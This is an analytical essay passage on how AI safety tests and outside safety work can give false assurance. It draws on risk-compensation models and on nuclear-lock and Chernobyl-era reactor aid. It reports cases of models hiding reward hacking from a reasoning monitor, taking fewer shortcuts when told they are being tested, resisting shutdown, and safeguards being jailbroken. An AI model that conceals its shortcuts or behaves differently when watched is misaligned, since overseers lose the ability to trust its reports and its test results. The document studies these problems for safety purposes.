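*Safety Washing*, a 2026 paper from the machine-learning conference ICML, uses nearly the same term as Ren and colleagues for a different problem. Ren and colleagues were concerned with gains in capability that pass for gains in safety. *Safety Washing* defines the term as the systematic overestimation of language models' safety by current evaluation methods. A benchmark can have one fault without the other. For example, a bias test that is unrelated to capability can still make a model look fairer than it is in a real hiring decision. Neither definition requires anyone to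 intend to mislead.

The paper lists five ways that scores come to overstate safety and argues that published results already provide evidence for each. Some plausible ways this can happen are familiar from guard models and shared tests. For example, a model may have already seen a test's public questions in training.

The paper also uses probability theory to distinguish what it calls structural decoupling from ordinary distribution shift. Distribution shift occurs when real users ask different things from what the test asks, and a developer can reduce it by collecting more realistic questions. If the gap between score and behaviour has a deeper cause, such as a model that acts differently whenever it recognises a test, more questions of the same kind will not close it.

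The paper uses these ideas to build a Safety Washing Index, a checklist an auditor can use to grade an evaluation against several criteria. It also discusses what model cards should disclose and what regulators should require. The index could help a buyer who can't test a model, but it is most useful when an outside auditor fills it in, because a company could grade its own evaluation and advertise the result.

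### Google's accidental penalty

During training, a model earns a reward for solutions that pass an automatic check. Sometimes it can pass the check with a shortcut that doesn't properly solve the problem, which researchers call reward hacking. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and they often mention a shortcut as they take it. In 2025, OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring* showed that GPT-4o could detect shortcuts taken by a stronger model, o3-mini, by reading this reasoning. This could be far more effective than watching only the stronger model's actions and outputs.

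Developers could respond by penalising a model whenever its reasoning mentions a shortcut. OpenAI found that light penalties produced more capable and better-behaved models, but that under strong enough penalties, models learned to keep their intentions out of their reasoning. In *The Most Forbidden Technique*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz concluded that developers should never train on the signal they use to detect misbehaviour, because they will lose that signal.

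Google accidentally broke this rule in a training run where a penalty for shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. The run was small and didn't lead to a production model, but Google analysed it to estimate the effect of such training. Google wrote in its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, that shortcut language in the model's reasoning became 61% less frequent over the course of training. Cheng (2026) quoted the passage in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong.

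A developer that saw only this figure would conclude that the model had improved, because the penalty was meant to discourage shortcuts and the most convenient measure of them had fallen by more than half. If 61% were the true cut in the failure rate, use of the model could grow to about two and a half times its old level before total harm rose.

Google also examined the solutions and found that features associated with shortcuts had become 26% more common. It compared the solutions with the reasoning to count the shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them. These rose from 11.2% of all shortcuts at the start of training to 36.4% at the end. The table converts these percentages into counts, starting from 100 shortcuts and assuming that the total also rose by 26%.

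| | Start of training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts the model mentioned | 89 | 80 |
| Shortcuts it did not mention | 11 | 46 |
| All shortcuts | 100 | 126 |

On this estimate, the number of openly mentioned shortcuts fell by only about a tenth, while unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled. Even the 61% figure therefore exaggerates the change in what the model disclosed, because it is a count of words, and a model can mention the same shortcut in fewer words.

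Google also did a comparable run in which the penalty no longer had access to the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop. Whether it also caused the 26% rise is less clear, since shortcuts might have become more common anyway as training went on. A single small run can't establish how large the effect would be in a production model, but it does show that mentions of shortcuts can fall while shortcuts become more common.

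A less careful developer could easily copy the penalty and leave out the check. The penalty needs little more than a second model to read the reasoning, whereas checking solutions requires someone to work out what a shortcut looks like in each kind of task. Following Mowshowitz's rule would be better and in theory takes almost no effort, but a company can break it by accident, as Google did.

Even written reasoning that nobody has penalised is an incomplete record of how a model reached its answer. Conmy reports an experiment that asked models, in separate conversations, whether X was bigger than Y and whether Y was bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both and gave a coherent argument each time. The rate of these contradictions reached 13% in one production model, but was 0.37% for DeepSeek's R1 and 0.04% for Anthropic's Sonnet 3.7 with its reasoning switched on. Written reasoning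 is therefore well worth reading, as long as the developer has another way to check what the model did.

### What a passed test is worth

Another problem, which affects almost any kind of test, is that a model may consider whether it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute published results from its pre-release tests of models in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings from 凤凰网, says that in 96% of the runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated.

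A model that considers whether it is being tested may still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring the effect. Investigators looked inside the model for signs that it was treating a situation as a test, and a judge scored how far this had influenced what it did. The judge linked the awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of the transcripts, compared with between 32% and 36% for three earlier Anthropic models. cheema objects that Anthropic barely estimates whether the awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much, so readers can't tell how much less they should trust the results.

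One informal experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave two Anthropic models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without an opening line identifying it as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour.

| Model | Took a shortcut, no announcement | Took a shortcut, test announced |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 57% | 53% |
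| Claude Fable 5.2 | 34% | 7% |

Someone who ran only the announced test would think that the new model had cut the rate of shortcuts by 87%. Without the announcement, the cut was 40%. Both improvements are real, but the difference matters if people respond by using the model more. With an 87% cut, users would still get fewer shortcuts in total if they used the model seven times as much, while with a 40% cut that benefit disappears once use grows by about 70%. peralice calls the work very tentative. It took a couple of days and tested only the one change of wording that had seemed most likely to reveal a difference. The task without the announcement was still a test, so the 34% figure does not measure the rate in ordinary use.

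Passing a safety test can be much weaker evidence that a model is sound if faulty models recognise the test. Suppose 100 of 200 models have a serious fault, and a test catches 90% of the faulty models and never fails a sound one. Ten faulty models pass along with the 100 sound ones, so a model that passes has a 9% chance of being faulty. Now suppose 80 of the faulty models recognise the test and behave well during it. The test catches 18 of the other 20, so 82 faulty models pass. A model that passes now has a 45% chance of being faulty, only slightly below the 50% chance before testing.

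The same problem applies to tests of ability. A model that completes a difficult hacking task in a test has shown that it can do it, but one that fails may be capable of more than the test showed. Bengio and colleagues warn that dangerous capabilities could therefore go undetected before a model's release.

### What a flawed test still finds

In the worse version of that example, the test still finds 18 faulty models that a developer running no test would miss. This is the best reply to the whole line of criticism. When a model recognises a test, a pass becomes less informative, but a failure loses much less of its value. A failure can still mislead somewhat, because a model that thinks a situation is artificial might take risks there that it would avoid with real users, but a developer would be unwise to ignore it.

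Flawed tests have found serious problems. Fangcun's tests exposed the shutdown resistance of DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, even though the model often seemed to recognise that it was being tested. Tests can also be useful without settling a question. Bengio and colleagues note that several companies released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

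Outside testing has also helped to improve safeguards. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* reported that the institute had found a way past the safeguards of every system it tested. But the time its testers needed to find a universal jailbreak, a general method of defeating a model's safeguards, rose about 40-fold between one generation of models and the next, from minutes to several hours. Companies use the institute's findings to strengthen their safeguards, according to the UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet*. The government has an interest in presenting its institute as effective, but the testers' working time is a fairly robust measure, because it doesn't depend on what a model says about itself and a model can't raise it simply by knowing more science.

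The reply, like the case for other simple measures, is strongest for a developer with a high baseline risk. It also assumes that the developer fixes the problems the test finds. If the developer publishes the passes and ignores the failures, the test mainly produces false assurance, and customers might be safer with no score. Companies have a commercial reason to publish passes, so buyers need some way to judge how far to trust them. A developer could help by reporting how much its model's behaviour changes when someone tells the model it is being tested. peralice found such runs expensive, but one person got a rough answer for two models within days.

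## A model of developers who trade safety gains for capability

A test that finds a fault reduces risk if the developer fixes the fault and changes nothing else. But the developer may respond with risk compensation, treating the safer system as a reason to release a more powerful one. In the standard example, the economist Sam Peltzman argued in 1975 that drivers had largely cancelled the benefits of safer cars by driving more dangerously. In *Notes on risk compensation*, the economist Philip Trammell suggests that training on human feedback, which makes AI systems more reliable, may have made some companies comfortable releasing more capable ones.

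The evidence from other fields is mixed. Researchers have found strong signs of compensation in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series, but many studies elsewhere have found little or none. Trammell still thinks the effect is real, because drivers would obviously take more care if their steering wheels had metal spikes pointing at their chests. He adds that drivers may take years to notice that cars have become safer, so a study done soon after a change could miss their response. Both points are fair, but the spike example only shows that people respond to a very large change in danger, and a possible long delay makes the hypothesis hard to refute.

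### One developer's choice

Trammell's model has one developer and some outsiders who do safety work. The outsiders supply an amount of safety work, S. The developer then chooses C, which stands for how capable its AI is, how widely it deploys it, or both. A catastrophe is worth 0 to the developer, and avoiding one is worth C + k. The constant k is the value the developer puts on a world without AI, compared with a catastrophe. If k is positive, the developer would rather have no AI than a catastrophe, which Trammell considers the more typical case. The developer maximises

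(C + k) × P,

where P is the chance of avoiding catastrophe. Trammell assumes that

P = exp(−C/S).

With no AI, P is 1. It falls as C grows, but more slowly when there is more safety work. The developer's choice follows in four steps:

1. A small increase in C raises the value of a good outcome at a proportional rate of 1/(C + k).
2. The same increase lowers P at a proportional rate of 1/S.
3. The developer stops where the two rates are equal, which gives C = S − k. If S is less than k, it builds nothing.
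4. Putting this C into the formula for P gives P = exp(k/S − 1) whenever S is greater than k.

As S grows, k/S shrinks, so P falls from 1 towards about 0.37. More safety work makes a catastrophe more likely because the developer increases C by a larger factor than the outsiders increase S. With k = 1, for example, when the outsiders double S from 2 to 4, the developer triples C from 1 to 3.

This can't continue forever, because at some point more capability or wider deployment does the developer more harm than good. Trammell therefore adds a cap on C. Once the developer reaches the cap, further safety work raises P in the ordinary way. He compares this with aviation. If aircraft still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes than there are now. After flying became common, further safety work greatly reduced the chance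 of a crash on each flight, because airlines and passengers had little to gain from flying more recklessly.

### A calculating developer and a careless one

Suppose k is 1 and the cap is 4. A calculating developer weighs the risk and chooses C as above, while a careless one is already at the cap and stays there.

| Safety work (S) | C chosen by the calculating developer | Its chance of avoiding catastrophe | The careless developer's chance (C = 4) |
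|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.67 | 0.67 |

The careless developer cannot compensate for the help it gets, so all of that help lowers its risk. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 2% to 45% as S goes from 1 to 5, which is probably the best theoretical argument for giving safety tools to less careful developers. Over the same range, the calculating developer's chance falls from 100% to 45%. The outsiders would have to raise S to 8 to bring it back to the 61% it had at S = 2.

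The calculating developer's expected payoff, (C + k) × P, rises from 1 at S = 1 to 1.21, 2.25 and 3.35 in the later rows, so the extra risk is worth taking by the developer's own standards. Whether other people should agree depends on how the benefits and risks are shared. The case against helping is strongest when bystanders bear much of the risk and get little of the benefit.

### When the developer misjudges its safety

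In this model, false assurance harms the calculating developer, which takes risk seriously, more than the careless one. Suppose the calculating developer has S = 2 but believes it has S = 4. It chooses C = 3, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.22, compared with 0.61 if it had known the truth. Its expected payoff is then 4 × 0.22, or about 0.89, which is less than the 1 it would have got by building nothing. The careless developer's chance stays at 0.14 under the same mistaken belief, because it was going to choose C = 4 anyway.

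However, a developer may be careless because of a false belief. One that has S = 2 but thinks it has 5 or more will also go to the cap. Telling it the truth would raise its chance from 0.14 to 0.61, as much as quadrupling its safety work to 8. Trammell therefore recommends using tests to show developers that a system is more dangerous than they think. Such tests don't help with a developer that already knows the risk and doesn't care.

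The same numbers also help with safety practices that work only up to a point. Suppose a filter raises S from 2 to 4 for systems up to C = 1, and does nothing for more capable ones. What happens depends on what the calculating developer believes:

- If it understands the filter's limits, it stays at C = 1, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe rises from 0.61 to 0.78.
- If the filter really did work at every level, it would move to C = 3, and its chance would fall to 0.47.
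- If it wrongly believes that the filter works at every level, it moves to C = 3 without the extra protection, and its chance falls to 0.22.

A limited safety practice can therefore be safer than a general one, as long as the developer knows its limits. Trammell's advice is similar. All else being equal, he would rather improve the safety of a medium-capability system that a company was going to deploy anyway than remove the fears that hold back a more dangerous one.

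### How much depends on the assumptions

The steady fall in P depends on the formula for survival. Trammell writes that his results also hold if P = S/(C + S), but not all of them do. With k = 1, the developer's payoff under that formula keeps rising with C whenever S is above 1, so the developer raises C to the cap as soon as S passes that point. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe drops from 1 to about 0.2 when it starts building. Further help then raises that chance to 0.33 at S = 2, 0.56 at S = 5 and 0.71 at S = 10. Under both formulas, safety work raises risk when it leads a developer to build something it otherwise wouldn't have built. Whether later help also raises risk depends on how P actually varies with S and C, which nobody has measured.

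The cap, the point where more capability or wider deployment stops benefiting the developer, can also move. A reputation for safety may attract enough customers to raise it, and a careless developer would then expand along with its market. In the original formula, P depends only on the ratio of C to S, so the help has no benefit if the cap grows by the same factor as the safety work. For example, if S rises from 2 to 5 and the cap rises from 4 to 10, P stays at 0.14 for the careless developer.

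A developer that gets outside help may cut its own safety work, a response that Trammell's main model leaves out. According to *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, companies fund safety until another dollar spent on it earns them no more than a dollar spent on capability. Outsiders who do commercially useful safety work therefore mostly replace work that the companies would have paid for. This is less of a problem with careless developers, since they have little to cut. If a developer that does 1 unit of safety work receives 4 more from outside and then stops its own, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is 0.37. That chance would have been 0.45 if it had continued its own work, and 0.02 without the outside help.

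The post's other concern seems more serious for careless developers. Safety work prevents visible failures, which reduces alarm and so leads to less effort later. xAI, for instance, added its first keyword filters just after an outsider publicised that it had none. But this is a weak reason to withhold protection, because the alarm comes from people being harmed or nearly harmed.

Perhaps the model's most important assumption is that developers are holding back at all. A reader of Trammell's post objected that AI companies were already going roughly as fast as they could, so they had no restraint to relax and safety work was simply good. Trammell largely agreed about the present but thought there was a good chance this would change as the systems became more dangerous. There are some signs of such a change. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, note that Anthropic's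 chief executive called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI so that safety research could catch up, and that the heads of other leading American AI companies soon voiced support, though this doesn't show that the companies have slowed down. If they do start to hold back, they will become more like the calculating developer, and people who give them safety tools will have to worry more that they will trade the safety gains for capability.

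### Adding competitors

Trager, Bova and colleagues (2022), in *Safety-Performance Tradeoff Model Web App*, ask whether safety breakthroughs always lead to safer AI when several companies compete. Modeling Cooperation, the group that built the app with Trager, explains the model with a curve showing the safest system a company can build at each level of performance. A breakthrough raises the curve, so a company could keep the same performance and be safer. But the company could also build a more powerful system at its old level of risk, and competition pushes it in that direction. In some cases this cancels the whole safety gain.

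This model also has a limit, which Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary. Beyond it, more performance is prohibitively expensive, so a company at the boundary cannot trade safety gains for performance, and those gains always reduce risk. A company well below the boundary may trade away every small gain, leaving total safety unchanged until the cost of making systems safe falls far enough for the company to reach the boundary. Safety also stays flat in Trammell's model when k is 0. The developer then sets C equal to S, and its chance of avoiding catastrophe stays at 0.37 until it reaches the cap.

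Modeling Cooperation considers it "highly unlikely" that a safety improvement would raise total risk in practice. In its model, that happens only if the improvement works at every level of performance and a particular formula determines who wins the race. Many partial safety practices fail the first condition. A filter trained on today's attacks, for example, may not work on a much more capable system. The second condition is less reassuring, because Trammell's model produces a net increase in risk without a race. But he assumes that a developer can be perfectly safe by building nothing, which is much less plausible when its rivals will build anyway. He also thinks that in most cases developers probably trade away only part of a safety gain.

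*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) estimates how much of a safety gain companies could lose by racing faster. It models three companies racing to develop AI that surpasses human scientists, with an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If safety research became 25% more productive and the companies kept the same speed, the risk would fall to 63%. In the model, however, they raise the share of their computing power spent on capability research from 50% to 61%, and the risk falls only to 66%. For the larger improvements Gan tried, this response offset between 26% and 34% of the safety gain. The inputs are illustrative, so these results are not forecasts, but they show that companies can offset a substantial part of a safety gain and still end up safer.

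Gan applies the model to the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies, including Anthropic and xAI, signed in September 2026. The accord commits them to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed. In his model the audits can lower risk, but each company still gains as much as before from going faster.

Competition can also drive companies to the cap. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues that a catastrophe would hit the winner and the losers alike, so it cancels out when each company compares racing with waiting. Companies then deploy their systems "as if the risk were not there". If that is right, even companies that understand the danger behave like the careless developer, and safety work helps.

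Fudenberg and Koh get a less bleak result from a model of two firms that each choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a steady pace. A firm that gets ahead of safety research exposes both to a disaster that would end their profits. A great enough danger rules out a permanent race. Faster safety research also makes mutual restraint easier to sustain, because firms that keep to the safe pace give up less growth. But a safety practice that only makes it less dangerous to exceed that pace tends to encourage racing.

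### Whether to help the leader or the laggard

Modeling Cooperation finds that making only the leader's technology safer can reduce risk. Helping the laggard can also reduce risk when the leader is at the performance boundary, presumably because the leader then can't respond to a stronger rival by taking more risk. Otherwise, helping the laggard may make the race closer.

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) examines a related case, in which a subsidy makes computing power cheaper for one competitor. A large enough subsidy makes a disaster very unlikely, because the company gets so far ahead that it can spend heavily on safety. But a small subsidy can reduce safety. Supporting a company that is much more safety-conscious than its rivals usually improves safety, while supporting one that is only somewhat more so often reduces it. This is a reason not to back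 a company just because its safety grade is slightly better. It applies less to giving a company safety tools, because a company can use cheap computing power to build a more capable system but has little use for a content filter beyond filtering content.

### When only the careful companies adopt a practice

*Technical AI Safety Research Plausibly Increases P(doom) Absent Vastly More Advocacy* (2026) makes a different argument, that safety research backfires because the wrong companies adopt it. "P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe. The paper assumes that companies with more capable AI improve it faster, that careful companies develop AI more slowly than reckless ones, and that reckless companies are more dangerous. It also assumes that without strong advocacy and policy work, careful companies will adopt more of the new safety standards than reckless ones do.

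Suppose researchers show that additional safeguards are necessary. Careful companies adopt them and slow down, while reckless ones carry on. Investors prefer the faster companies, whose better AI helps them build the next version, so a small lead becomes a large one. Eventually the careful companies are very safe but have almost no influence. The essay ranks this outcome below weak research with weak policy, because in that case the careful companies stay close enough to compete for the lead. It ranks strong research with strong policy highest, because everyone then has to slow down. It does not cover strong policy with weak research.

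The argument is coherent, but the careful company's chance of leading has to fall a lot before total risk rises. Suppose it has a 60% chance of leading and a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe if it leads, while a reckless rival would have a 50% chance of causing one if it led instead. Total risk is 0.6 × 20% + 0.4 × 50% = 32%. Suppose new safety work then halves the careful company's risk to 10% and the rival ignores it. Total risk rises only if the careful company's chance of leading drops below 45%. If the rival adopts part of the safety work and its risk falls to 40%, the careful company's chance of leading would have to drop below 27%.

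The essay's argument therefore depends largely on reckless companies adopting no safety practices. It becomes much weaker if they adopt even part of one, which its author acknowledges as one way the argument could be wrong. The record mostly shows partial adoption, even at xAI.

The essay's author considers the second premise, that safety slows a company down, perhaps the weakest. In Gan's rough model, a company that halved the share of its computing power used for capability research would finish in 22.1 months instead of 18, because its total computing power keeps growing in the meantime. Gan assumes that each month of head start multiplies a company's odds of winning the commercial prize by about 1.08, so the careful company in the example would have to lose about eight months for its chance to fall from 60% to 45%, and about 19 months for it to fall to 27%. Most safety practices take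 away far less than half of a company's research. But Gan leaves out investors moving their money to the leader, the effect that worries the essay's author most.

So far, the less careful developers have not taken the lead. Z.ai and DeepSeek have much lower safety grades than the leading American companies, and their models still trail the best closed models at hacking. Wealth may explain both the higher grades and the lead, since rich companies can afford safety teams and the best chips. Customers may also prefer a safer supplier, although the author points out that businesses worry more about leaked data than about global catastrophe.

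The argument also assumes that careful companies stay careful as they fall behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a player 1.5 steps forward instead of 1 and earned more immediately, but it increased the player's chance of a setback, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90% depending on the group. The researchers predicted that people would play more safely when the maximum risk was higher, but found no significant difference between the 60% and 90% groups. This is some evidence against Trammell's picture of a developer that adjusts precisely to the level of risk.

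In an exploratory analysis of 338 people playing a two-player game, participants were more likely to choose the unsafe option after their opponent had done so. They also tended to take more risk when they were behind, though the evidence for this was weaker. The game was short and players risked setbacks only to themselves, so the experiment is a limited guide to how companies would behave. But it suggests that a careful company losing the race may abandon its safeguards before it becomes irrelevant. Some leading companies have already cited their competitors when weakening their promises to pause.

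## Sharing nuclear safety technology with rivals

Governments had to decide whether to help a feared rival with safety long before AI companies did. In the early 1960s the United States began fitting its nuclear weapons with permissive action links (PALs), locks that keep a weapon from detonating until someone enters the right code. The soldiers guarding the weapon receive the code only with an order to use the weapon, so a rogue officer or a thief can't detonate it.

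President Kennedy's immediate concern was American nuclear weapons stationed with NATO allies. American officials wanted to guard against an ally seizing a weapon or "a psychotic attempt to fire one", according to the National Security Archive's *JFK Wondered Whether Control of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Assigned to NATO Allies*. In the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), Kennedy ordered locks for every nuclear weapon in NATO commands, including those held by American forces.

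The case for giving such locks to a rival is mostly selfish. If a Soviet officer had launched a missile without permission, Americans would have been among the victims, and their government might have struck back before learning that nobody in Moscow had ordered the attack. A lock also doesn't increase a weapon's range or explosive power. But it prevents only unauthorised use, so a leader can still order a strike.

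### Four American decisions

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares four decisions about sharing in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024).

| Rival | Period | Technology | American decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | 1961–1963 | Basic | Shared |
| China | 1990–1999 | Complex | Withheld |
| Pakistan | 1998–2003 | Complex | Withheld |
| Russia | 1994–2007 | Complex | Shared |

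Ding's explanation is based on how complicated the technology is. The first PALs were simple enough that American officials could explain them without giving away sensitive weapons information, a point also made in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025). Soviet engineers could build their own version from the idea. Later locks were part of the warhead's internal design. Sharing one of those requires engineers from both countries to meet repeatedly, because much of what they know isn't written down, and the country sharing the technology has to trust that these meetings won't reveal how its own weapons work.

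The United States had that kind of relationship with Russia. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the two countries' weapons laboratories began working together, and in 1994 their governments agreed to exchange technical information on warhead safety and security. The American relationship with Pakistan was much weaker. In *No PALs For Paks*, Lewis (2007) quotes a *New York Times* report that atomic scientists in the American government favoured sharing the technology, but officials at the State Department and elsewhere ruled that it would break American law and the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty. Some officials feared that the locks would teach Pakistan too much about American weapons, while the Pakistanis suspected that an American lock might contain a secret "kill switch". Fear of revealing too much had also stopped the Clinton administration from sharing the technology with China.

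Other explanations fit some of these cases. The legal objection could explain the refusal to help Pakistan, but it doesn't explain the refusal to help China well, because the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises China as a nuclear-weapon state. Russia in the 1990s was poor and disorganised, which made the danger of losing a warhead more urgent. It also had less to learn from American secrets because it already knew how to build advanced weapons. Four cases are too few to separate these influences from trust between engineers. Ding's account has the advantage of explaining why the United States helped the Soviet Union in the years of the Berlin and Cuban crises, when political trust was close to its lowest.

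### Which parts of a practice spread

If Ding is right, the parts of a safety practice that spread most easily are those a stranger can reproduce from a description. In AI these include the outline of a safety framework, a list of dangerous capabilities and a public test. How to get a model to show its full abilities in a test is harder to write down, and a company that teaches this to a rival may have to reveal how it trains its own models.

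But the explanation covers only whether a developer is able to copy a practice. A company can name an executive in charge of risk without learning how from a rival, yet many AI safety frameworks don't name one, which suggests that some companies don't want the constraint.

Guard models also don't fit the theory neatly. They are complex, but a deployer can run one as a finished file without understanding how its makers trained it. A modern PAL is much harder to share this way because engineers have to fit it to a particular warhead.

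### Whether locks make weapons more ready

Peter Feaver, a political scientist who studies the control of nuclear weapons, raised an objection to sharing even locks that work perfectly. A state without good locks may store its warheads apart from its missiles, which is inconvenient but makes unauthorised use very difficult. With good locks, its leaders might feel safe enough to keep the weapons assembled and ready. This would be risk compensation by a government. According to RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), American officials feared that better control would lead Pakistan to keep its weapons at higher readiness and so increase the total risk.

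The effect of sharing locks depends heavily on what the state would have done without them. Suppose, using invented numbers, that it has 100 warheads, and that the yearly chance of unauthorised use is 1 in a million for each warhead in storage, 1 in 10,000 for each assembled weapon without a lock, and 1 in 100,000 for each assembled weapon with one.

| | Yearly chance of unauthorised use |
|---|---|
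| In storage | 0.01% |
| Assembled, no locks | 1% |
| Assembled, with locks | 0.1% |

The locks cut the risk tenfold if the state would have assembled its weapons anyway, but raise it tenfold if the state assembles them only because it has the locks. Even if a state with locks is certain to assemble its weapons, giving it the locks lowers the expected risk as long as the chance that it would have assembled them without locks was above about 9%.

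The best evidence for Feaver's mechanism comes from the United States. According to the National Security Archive, Kennedy and his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, halted the spread of nuclear weapons to NATO forces until there were plans to install the locks. The prospect of locks therefore removed an obstacle to deploying more weapons in more places. The June 1962 order for the locks covered weapons "to be dispersed" as well as those already in Europe. This doesn't show that the locks raised the risk, because the allies already had many weapons without locks, and Kennedy might have been pressured to resume the deployments anyway.

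Pakistan is weaker evidence against the mechanism. After the Americans refused to share their locks, Pakistan developed a simpler code system. Khan (2019), in *Nuclear Command, Control and Communications (NC3)*, writes that Pakistan still kept its warheads in tightly guarded storage in peacetime while its forces trained with the missiles elsewhere. Its locks had evidently not led it to keep its whole arsenal ready. Khan is a former Pakistani brigadier, and outsiders can check little of his account because Pakistan deliberately keeps its system opaque.

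Khan expects this to change in a crisis. Pakistan would probably move its short-range weapons out of their garrisons, since an enemy can bomb a storage site more easily than it can find scattered weapons. Scattering them would increase the risk of accidents, theft and unauthorised launch, but Pakistan's planners would put the arsenal's survival first. Fear of an Indian attack thus seems to affect the decision to move the weapons more than the quality of the locks does. American submarines support this, since they carried missiles ready to fire for decades before the Navy fitted coded locks in the 1990s. If states move their weapons out of storage for military reasons, the locks are most useful when the weapons are most exposed, and Feaver's objection is much weaker.

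### Western aid to Soviet-designed reactors

Western governments tried partial safety practices on a larger scale in civil nuclear power, where they paid to improve reactors that they wanted to close. In April 1986 a reactor exploded at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, and contaminated more than 60,000 square miles of Ukraine, Belarus and Russia. GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (2000), a report by the US Congress's audit office, counted 59 Soviet-designed reactors still running in 2000. Western experts generally agreed that 25 of these fell well below international standards and that upgrading them fully would cost too much. Fourteen were RBMKs, the type that exploded at Chernobyl, and 11 were VVER 440 Model 230s, an early model of another design. Among other faults, they lacked the steel-lined concrete dome that usually keeps radioactive material in after an accident.

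The G7 group of rich countries started an aid programme in 1992 to reduce the danger quickly and to get the worst reactors closed as soon as practicable. By late 1999 the United States and 20 other countries and international organisations had contributed about $1.9 billion, of which about $545 million was American.

Much of the American money paid for training and procedures. The Department of Energy reported that it had trained more than 6,000 operators and installed seven training simulators. It had also fitted eight reactors with displays showing the state of their safety systems, and completed fire-safety upgrades at five sites. American advisers helped write emergency instructions that let operators stabilise a reactor before working out what had gone wrong, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission helped Ukraine's regulator build an emergency centre.

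The donors left some basic work undone. Soviet nuclear plants had more than 100 fires between 1980 and 1988, yet Ukrainian plants still needed about 2,000 metal fire doors to replace wooden ones. A Ukrainian company had stopped making the doors because the plants couldn't afford them. The Department of Energy had allocated about $7.5 million to a laboratory near Chernobyl, and GAO objected that the laboratory did not directly improve reactor safety. The department replied that the laboratory helped win Ukraine's agreement to close Chernobyl, and promised more money for fire doors.

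Experts from 32 countries and international organisations concluded in 1999 that the countries operating these reactors had made significant progress on safety. Hungary and the Czech Republic had made the most progress, Slovakia less, and Russia the least. Nobody could say how far the risk had fallen, because the plants had only recently begun to keep standard safety records and there was no baseline. No reactor of either high-risk type has since had an accident on the scale of Chernobyl, but such accidents are so rare that this is weak evidence that the aid worked.

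### Whether the aid kept unsafe reactors running

GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1994) warned that without a commitment to close the reactors, the aid might encourage plants to keep running them. When GAO's *Nuclear Safety* (1996) came out, none of the highest-risk reactors had closed and Armenia had restarted one. In 2000, experts from Austria, Finland, Sweden, Britain and the International Atomic Energy Agency told GAO that the aid had encouraged plants to keep operating. Russia's economy minister had nearly confirmed this in May 1999, when he thanked the donors for helping Russia modernise its reactors, including those the donors wanted closed.

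The donors tried to make the reactors safer without extending their lives, but it was hard to do one without the other. In June 1999 the Department of Energy refused to replace a main steam isolation valve at one of the older Russian reactors because the work might extend the plant's life. Such a valve is a safety device that closes off the steam line if a pipe breaks. Training raised the same difficulty, since it made one plant both safer and more profitable to run. Officials at that plant, Khmelnytskyi in Ukraine, said that practice on an American simulator had taught operators to handle a real incident without shutting the reactor down, which saved $600,000 worth of electricity.

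The aid also produced some false assurance. Nearly every Soviet-designed plant had undergone at least part of a probabilistic risk assessment, a calculation of how often various faults might lead to an accident. These assessments are useful mainly because engineers examine the whole design systematically, and the final figure is uncertain and easy to manipulate. But American experts found that countries were increasingly citing such figures as proof that their plants were now safe, and several of the experts considered a Lithuanian presentation about one of Lithuania's RBMK reactors misleading.

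Still, the countries had much stronger reasons than foreign aid to keep the reactors. In 1997 nuclear power supplied 14% of Russia's electricity, 47% of Ukraine's and 83% of Lithuania's. The plants also heated nearby homes, and each employed thousands of people who had nowhere else to work. A 1993 study by the World Bank and other institutions estimated that replacing the highest-risk reactors would cost about $21 billion, more than ten times what donors eventually gave for safety. Without the aid, most of the reactors would probably have kept running, but with worse fire protection and less well-trained operators. A British expert accepted that the aid had encouraged plants to keep operating, but still thought donors had to keep reducing the risk.

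The harm formula from the opening section gives a rough test of whether the aid reduced harm, with years of operation as the exposure. Bulgaria agreed in 1993 to close its oldest reactors by 1998, but the first two closed around the start of 2003, so they ran for about ten years after the agreement instead of five. If the aid caused the whole delay, it had to halve the yearly risk to keep total expected harm from rising, whereas any improvement was a gain if it caused none of the delay.

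### How donors tied money to closure

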